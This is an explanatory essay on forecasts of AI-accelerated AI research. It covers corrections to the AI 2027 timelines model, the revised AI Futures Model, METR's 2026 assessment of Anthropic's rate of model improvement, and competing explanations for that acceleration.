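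The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus 1, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway to the SC, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06x, while the intended method gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87x. Fixing this alone delayed the median SC date by nine months. The same change would hardly affect the takeoff forecast, where the value halfway from 5x to 25x would be 10.8x instead of 11.2x.

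The old timelines model's second fault was that it left out diminishing returns. It assumed that a constant multiplier of 2 would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as it lasted. But the multiplier measures progress relative to unaided humans, who would also slow down as research got harder. Suppose a company's cumulative research doubles every year without AI. A permanent multiplier of 2 would eventually double the total, which puts the company one year ahead of where it would have been without AI. In the old model, that lead would have grown by a year every year.

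Lifland explained on AXRP why the takeoff forecast doesn't have this fault. The human-only time between two milestones already reflects how hard that research is, and the multiplier compares AIs with humans doing the same research. The human-only times could still be wrong, which is what the dispute over r is about.

Titotal's critique covered only the timelines model, and the AI Futures Project rejected most of it, including the objections to how the model extrapolates time horizons. The team paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic, whom Lifland credits with raising problems earlier. Fixing the issues the two critics had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. When the team published a new model in December 2025, it described the diminishing-returns fault as an assumption it had made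 without noticing.

### How the revised model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines timelines and takeoff in one simulation. It treats coding and research taste as separate skills and adds experiment compute as an input:

1. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
2. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one.
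3. The resulting research effort accumulates and makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
4. More efficient software and growing training compute produce AIs that are better at both coding and research taste.

Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would give a multiplier of only about 15x in this model. He expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from better research taste.

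The milestones are also easier to reach. The main coding milestone is now the Automated Coder (AC) instead of the SC. The AC only has to replace the company's human coders. It doesn't also have to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The SAR no longer has to meet the speed and number requirements either.

In the median case, research taste cannot sustain an explosion by itself. A tenfold gain in software efficiency makes research taste about 1.8 times as good but requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of about 2.1. The work grows faster than the AIs' ability to do it, so progress slows down. Taste alone gives an r (as defined earlier) of about 0.8, which is lower than Davidson's 1.2.

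The AI Futures Project compares the old and new models by the ratio of each doubling time of the multiplier to the previous one. If r is constant, this ratio is 2^(1/r − 1), and a ratio below 1 means each doubling is faster than the last. In the old model, r was 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, below the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had quoted. We can roughly reproduce both values from the forecast's own figures. Going from 25x to 250x takes 3.3 doublings of the multiplier and 1.2 doublings of cumulative research, so r is about 2.8. Going from 250x to 2,000x takes 3 and 1.9 doublings, so r is about 1.56.

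In the old model, each doubling therefore takes about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model's median case, it takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months at the old ratio and 13 years at the new one. The full new model is faster than this because it also includes better coding and more chips.

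Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The team based the new estimate on how fast AIs had moved through the range of human ability in other domains. This method is better than working backwards from a guess at how long humans alone would take, but research taste may not develop like other skills. Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how quickly it improves.

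The uncertainty is still very large. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone makes successive doublings faster, and in 17%, doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. Fast takeoffs are more likely if AI masters coding early. Among simulations that reach the SC in 2027, 35% speed up more sharply than the old model did.

### How the forecasts changed

With the median value for every parameter, the old timelines model put the SC in January 2027 if each doubling of time horizon took less progress than the last. The new one puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay as follows:

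| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI speeding up research before the SC | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for the growth of time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

The first row reflects both faults in the old timelines model and a more pessimistic view of how much partly capable AIs help. If time horizon had instead grown exponentially, the old model's date would have been September 2028 and the delay about three and a quarter years.

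The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. The old median from SC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) was about a year, and the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least that fast. With Lifland's parameters, it gives a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within one year and 43% within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. It also leaves out the possibility that companies would switch to research that needs less compute. But very slow takeoffs also became less likely, since growing compute can sustain progress when software improvements slow down.

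Kokotajlo trusted the new model less for takeoff than for timelines, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact parameter values. For example, in the AI Futures model, AI eventually automates all coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a model built and written up in about 15 hours, assumes instead that AI never automates quite all of AI R&D. By Amdahl's law, the work left to humans then limits how productive research labour can become, and the need for compute further reduces the effect of that productivity on progress.

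In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected another assumption that had made takeoff too fast. Until then, AIs in the revised model had benefited from better algorithms without waiting for a new training run. The updated version simulates the training of the leading AI, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The original forecast had the same problem. Its median time from SIAR to ASI was two months, and a single month-long training run would take half of that.

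## Measurements of the speedup from 2025 to November 2026

Nobody can measure the AI R&D progress multiplier directly, because that would require observing the same company doing its research without AI. Researchers have instead measured how long programmers take to finish a task, how productive staff think they are, and how quickly a company's models improve from all causes. Estimating the multiplier from any of these measurements requires further assumptions.

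### Coding and staff productivity

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked through a list of tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is a coding uplift of about 0.84x (1 ÷ 1.19). Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to make the work faster.

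METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, which are coding uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect. The true figures are probably higher. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost many of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 and couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

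Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own coding. In company surveys, their estimate rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's trial did. But if they always overestimate by the same proportion, the growth rate is still roughly right.

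Part of the growth in the surveys came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x, half of what the staff reported, and assumed the part above 1 would double every five months. He expected the Automated Coder, the revised model's coding milestone, to correspond to an uplift of about 20x. The part above 1 would have to double 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months. This simple extrapolation puts the milestone in spring 2028.

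METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey, from the company's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The amount of code a company produces is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argued that this implies a labour uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI can use more lines to do the same job. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

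By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting still larger gains in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This figure estimates labour uplift, not the speedup in coding alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

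### Why the multiplier looked behind schedule

In *AI 2027*, the multiplier reaches 1.9x by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, and that the multiplier was one of those that lagged.

The main reason was that the team had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, so even if the multiplier had grown during the year, it had made almost no progress along the scenario's curve. The team had no measured multiplier to check the prediction against, so the grade compares its later judgement with its earlier one.

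By then, a survey of Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median coding uplift of 2x. The AI Futures Project thought this implied a multiplier well below 2, because faster coding doesn't remove the limit on experiment compute. In August 2026 it raised its overall grade to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but the multiplier was still well behind the other measures.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

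METR's next study measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is a nonprofit that accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

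The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This measures overall progress, so it includes the effects of extra compute and new staff as well as AI's help with research.

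The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

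Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

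Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the evidence closest to the multiplier. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

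METR's conclusion is close to Anthropic's own, which makes it less likely that METR misread the data. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

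### From overall progress to the multiplier

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If the causes of the doubling multiply together and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, the speedup from AI is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74x. If the causes add up instead, it is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8x.

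A 1.7x speedup of overall progress requires a multiplier well above 1.7, because AI speeds up only the software half. By the April 2025 forecast's formula,

multiplier = 2 × 1.74 − 1 ≈ 2.5

If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research, the labour uplift needed is the square of the multiplier, or about 6x. The table applies the same steps to the values METR would not have found surprising.

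| Anthropic's pace relative to before | Due to AI (80%) | Multiplier | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.5x | 2x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 2.5x | 6x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 3.8x | 15x |

These multipliers are approximate because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas the definition compares a company with what a projected human workforce would achieve today. If research has become harder since 2024, that workforce would now progress more slowly than Anthropic did then, and the true multiplier would be higher.

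Lifland and colleagues place the 1.7x speedup five months ahead of the scenario, but the lead depends on how one converts the speedup to a multiplier. The scenario reaches a multiplier of 2.5 in January 2027, between the 2x of the latest Agent-1 and the 3x of Agent-2. *AI 2027*'s own rough conversion, in which a multiplier of 4 doubles overall progress, would give a multiplier of about 3.5, which the scenario reaches in February. Those dates are three or four months after METR's October assessment, so Anthropic would be ahead of the scenario on either conversion, though by slightly less than five months.

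Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, estimated a higher labour uplift in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times and squared it to get a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. Cotra then raised the figure to about 10x, equivalent to researchers working ten times as fast, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and so takes more and more labour to sustain.

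Cotra noted that 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. But the table's range is so wide that a self-report of either 3x or 12x could have seemed to confirm METR's assessment.

### The new forecasts

The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment. Even the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's parameters, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had also predicted a smaller speedup, of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

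Superforecasters in METR's 2025 pilot study gave a threefold speedup an 8% chance. METR's estimate also makes that forecast look low, though Anthropic has not yet reached that speedup.

Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. After METR's assessment, all the authors of the update expected one to arrive in 2027, provided that companies don't deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the SAR:

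| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Revised model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth of the multiplier per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of R&D tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
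| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. February 2027 is also the least secure of the dates, because Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding at least 96% of the model's runs and relying on the rest to forecast what happens next. When they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the remaining runs reached the SAR later.

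The authors looked for the cause of the model's miss in both its parameters and its structure. They called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The runs that match METR's estimate show one way the usual assumptions could have been too low. In the median case, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's by September 2026. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, which co-author Brendan Halstead cited in August, provide some independent evidence for this. In those tests, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

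Cotra's naive extrapolation gives faster progress than most of these methods. It reaches superintelligence within a year if better AIs speed up research and faster research produces still better AIs. That requires each round of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and the dispute over r is about whether it does.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic had no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration could be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, arriving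 later. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models, so a change in training methods can double the rate of improvement without any help from AI systems doing research.

METR agrees that other factors mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main cause. The published index scores aren't enough to establish whether it is. OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024, at a time when AI agents were too weak to explain it, so a lasting acceleration at Anthropic isn't enough to show that AI is responsible. The case for the 80% depends on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

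Anthropic may instead have made one large jump and then sped up by less than 2x. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at the arrival of the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, and this fitted the data quite well. But the scores of unreleased models kept rising quickly afterwards, which makes it harder to explain the data with a jump alone. dprkay guessed that Anthropic had only recently reached 2x and had spent much of 2026 nearer 1.5x.

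Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Extra staff raise overall progress, but they don't raise the multiplier if the company hires at its usual rate, because the imaginary company without AI would have hired them too.

### The case for slower progress

Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of AI's time horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

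This is strong evidence against reading benchmark horizons as the length of real projects that AI can finish alone. It is weaker evidence against a multiplier of 2.5, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks while humans manage the longer ones. Brinsa gives an example from METR's interviews of a researcher who used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but was now trying far more ideas. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. The slow growth of real-world horizons matters more for the SAR, which has to do the whole job.

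Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who objected to the April 2025 forecast, allowed for a temporary acceleration that would fade as experiment compute and data ran short, so even a multiplier of 2.5 would not refute their objection. Anthropic's compute and staff were still growing during its acceleration, so it doesn't show whether better AI could sustain the pace without that growth.
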